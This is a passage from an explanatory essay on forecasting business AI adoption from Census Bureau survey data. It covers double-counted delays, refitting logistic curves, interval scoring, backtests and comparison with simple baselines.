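The highest forecast is more than six times the lowest. The two lower rates describe all kinds of AI, including older systems that spread slowly, and the study treats McKinsey's rate as a lower bound for agents. The top rate may be right, but it is an assumption that the fits don't directly support. A forecaster who needs to know about delegation, for example to predict job losses, should report much more uncertainty about it than about adoption in general.

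### Counting each delay once

Each correction above lowers the forecast, and the same obstacle can easily be counted twice. Slow budgets, security reviews and distrust were already holding firms back in 2023 and 2025, so the BTOS series and any curve fitted to it include their effect. The half-speed correction counts these causes again, because past technologies spread slowly partly while firms reorganised and people learned to trust them. Applying it therefore assumes that these causes will matter more as AI reaches less eager firms.

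A forecaster who then takes off two more years "for reorganisation" counts the same obstacle a third time. With a ceiling of 50%, this lowers the 2030 forecast from 27% to 21%. The lower forecast implies that adoption grows by only about 1.5 percentage points a year after 2026, a third of its pace since 2024.

Reorganisation mostly delays results, so it should lower a forecast of productivity much more than a forecast of adoption. The ceiling also needs care, because Arnon's adoption rate is a share of only the tasks that are already worth automating. Multiplying that rate by a 50% ceiling for firms would remove the unsuitable work twice, once through the 23% and again through the ceiling.

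A forecaster can account for distrust by lowering the ceiling on adoption or by slowing the curve, but should do only one unless there is evidence that distrust has both effects. The simplest way to avoid counting an obstacle twice is to list the obstacles each correction covers and reject any new correction whose obstacle is already listed.

### Restating the forecast for a question that still exists

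Nobody can ever check the forecast of about 30%, because the Census Bureau no longer asks the question it concerns. Converting the forecast to the new wording doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the method. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 52%, while adding 7.3 points gives 37%.

It is better to refit the curves to the new series, even though it is short, using 17.3% for the round ending on 16 November 2025 and 25.0% for the round ending on 1 November 2026. The ceilings should be higher because more firms have some use for AI in the office than in production. The largest firms have already passed 40%, so 50% is a sensible lower end for the range of ceilings.

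| Ceiling | November 2028 | November 2030 | November 2030 at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 47% | 40% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 46% |

The four forecasts for 2030 run from 40% to 67%, with a median of about 46%. At full speed the curves give 44% and 57% for November 2029, on either side of the 50% that Wang and colleagues predict. This agreement only weakly supports either forecast, because theirs covers organisations in 45 countries and this one covers American firms with employees.

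### Forecast ranges

A single figure such as 46% is almost certain to be wrong, and it doesn't show how large the error might be. A forecaster can instead give a range with a probability, such as an 80% chance that the BTOS rate in November 2030 will be between 30% and 75%. The range should be wider than the gap between the lowest and highest curves, because all four curves assume a logistic shape and depend on the same two surveys. The curves also leave out a bust of the kind Roman and Bertolotti describe, and a new generation of AI that would raise the ceiling.

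Scoring has to reward a range for being narrow as well as for being right, or forecasters would say "between 0% and 100%" every time. A standard rule, the interval score, does both. For an 80% range,

score = width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the outcome falls outside it

and a lower score is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range, here 0.2. It makes an honest range the best policy on average. If adoption turns out to be 50%, the range from 30% to 75% scores 45, and a rival range from 45% to 55% scores only 10. If adoption turns out to be 62%, the wide range still scores 45, but the narrow one scores 10 + 10 × 7, or 80.

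One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, that is, whether their 80% ranges contain the truth about 80% of the time. The BTOS publishes adoption rates by industry, state and firm size, so a forecaster could make dozens of forecasts. But these would not be independent tests, because a recession or a much better AI model would push most of the rates in the same direction.

### Tests on past data

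A forecaster can test a method before 2030 with a backtest, which involves hiding the latest data, forecasting from what remains and comparing the result with the hidden figures. For example, from only the adoption rates for September 2023 (3.7%) and September 2024 (5.7%), a constant growth rate gives 8.8% for September 2025. A logistic curve with a 50% ceiling gives 8.6%, and a straight line gives 7.7%. The true figure was 9.6%, so all three forecasts were too low, and the constant growth rate came closest.

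Constant growth also gives 104% adoption for 2030. The ceiling hardly matters over one year, so a short backtest favours the method that ignores it. A backtest supports a forecast only over about the same horizon, and the BTOS has not run long enough to test a five-year forecast. A forecaster has to test the method on older technologies instead, as Wagenvoort did, and the typical errors there were more than a factor of two.

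A backtest can look better than it should if the forecaster chooses the ceiling or shape of the curve after seeing how the hidden years turned out, or reports only the starting date that worked best. Fixing the rules in advance and repeating the test from every possible starting date guards against both problems.

### Comparison with simple baselines

A model's error is hard to judge without a baseline. The obvious baselines are no change, a straight-line continuation of the recent trend, and, for the BTOS, firms' own expectations for six months ahead. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that firms' expectations have been within two points of the truth on average, so a model that misses by three points adds nothing.

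The table compares forecasts from these baselines with forecasts from the curves. Each forecast uses only the survey rounds ending between 16 November 2025 and 3 May 2026 to predict the rate for the round ending on 1 November 2026. The actual rate was 25.0%.

| Method | Forecast | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.5% | −5.5 |
| Straight line | 21.9% | −3.1 |
| Logistic curve, 50% ceiling | 22.0% | −3.0 |
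| Logistic curve, 90% ceiling | 22.1% | −2.9 |
| Constant growth | 22.2% | −2.8 |
| Firms' own expectations | 22.7% | −2.3 |

Every method forecast too little adoption, because adoption sped up over the summer. The firms' forecasts were the most accurate. The two logistic curves were barely more accurate than a straight line, so using a diffusion model for a six-month forecast adds work for almost no gain.

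The firms' lead depends on the starting date, however. Yu and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures reported in late April, when 19.8% of firms used AI and 23.0% expected to be using it in six months. A straight line through the surveys up to that point also gives 23%, and the actual rate in early October was 24.6%. Moving the starting date by one or two survey rounds was enough to turn the firms' clear lead into a tie, so a forecaster should average over many starting dates before declaring any method the best.

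We have no expectations from the firms for 2030, so the fair baseline is a straight-line projection. A diffusion model counts as a correction only if it forecasts past technologies more accurately than a straight line does at the same stage of adoption.

The new series will soon provide some evidence about speed. Firms expect a rate of 28.2% by about May 2027, while the full-speed curves give 29% to 30% for that month and the half-speed curves give about 27%. Evidence about the ceiling will take longer. At full speed, the curves for the two ceilings stay within two points of each other until November 2027, and the gap does not exceed six points until November 2028.
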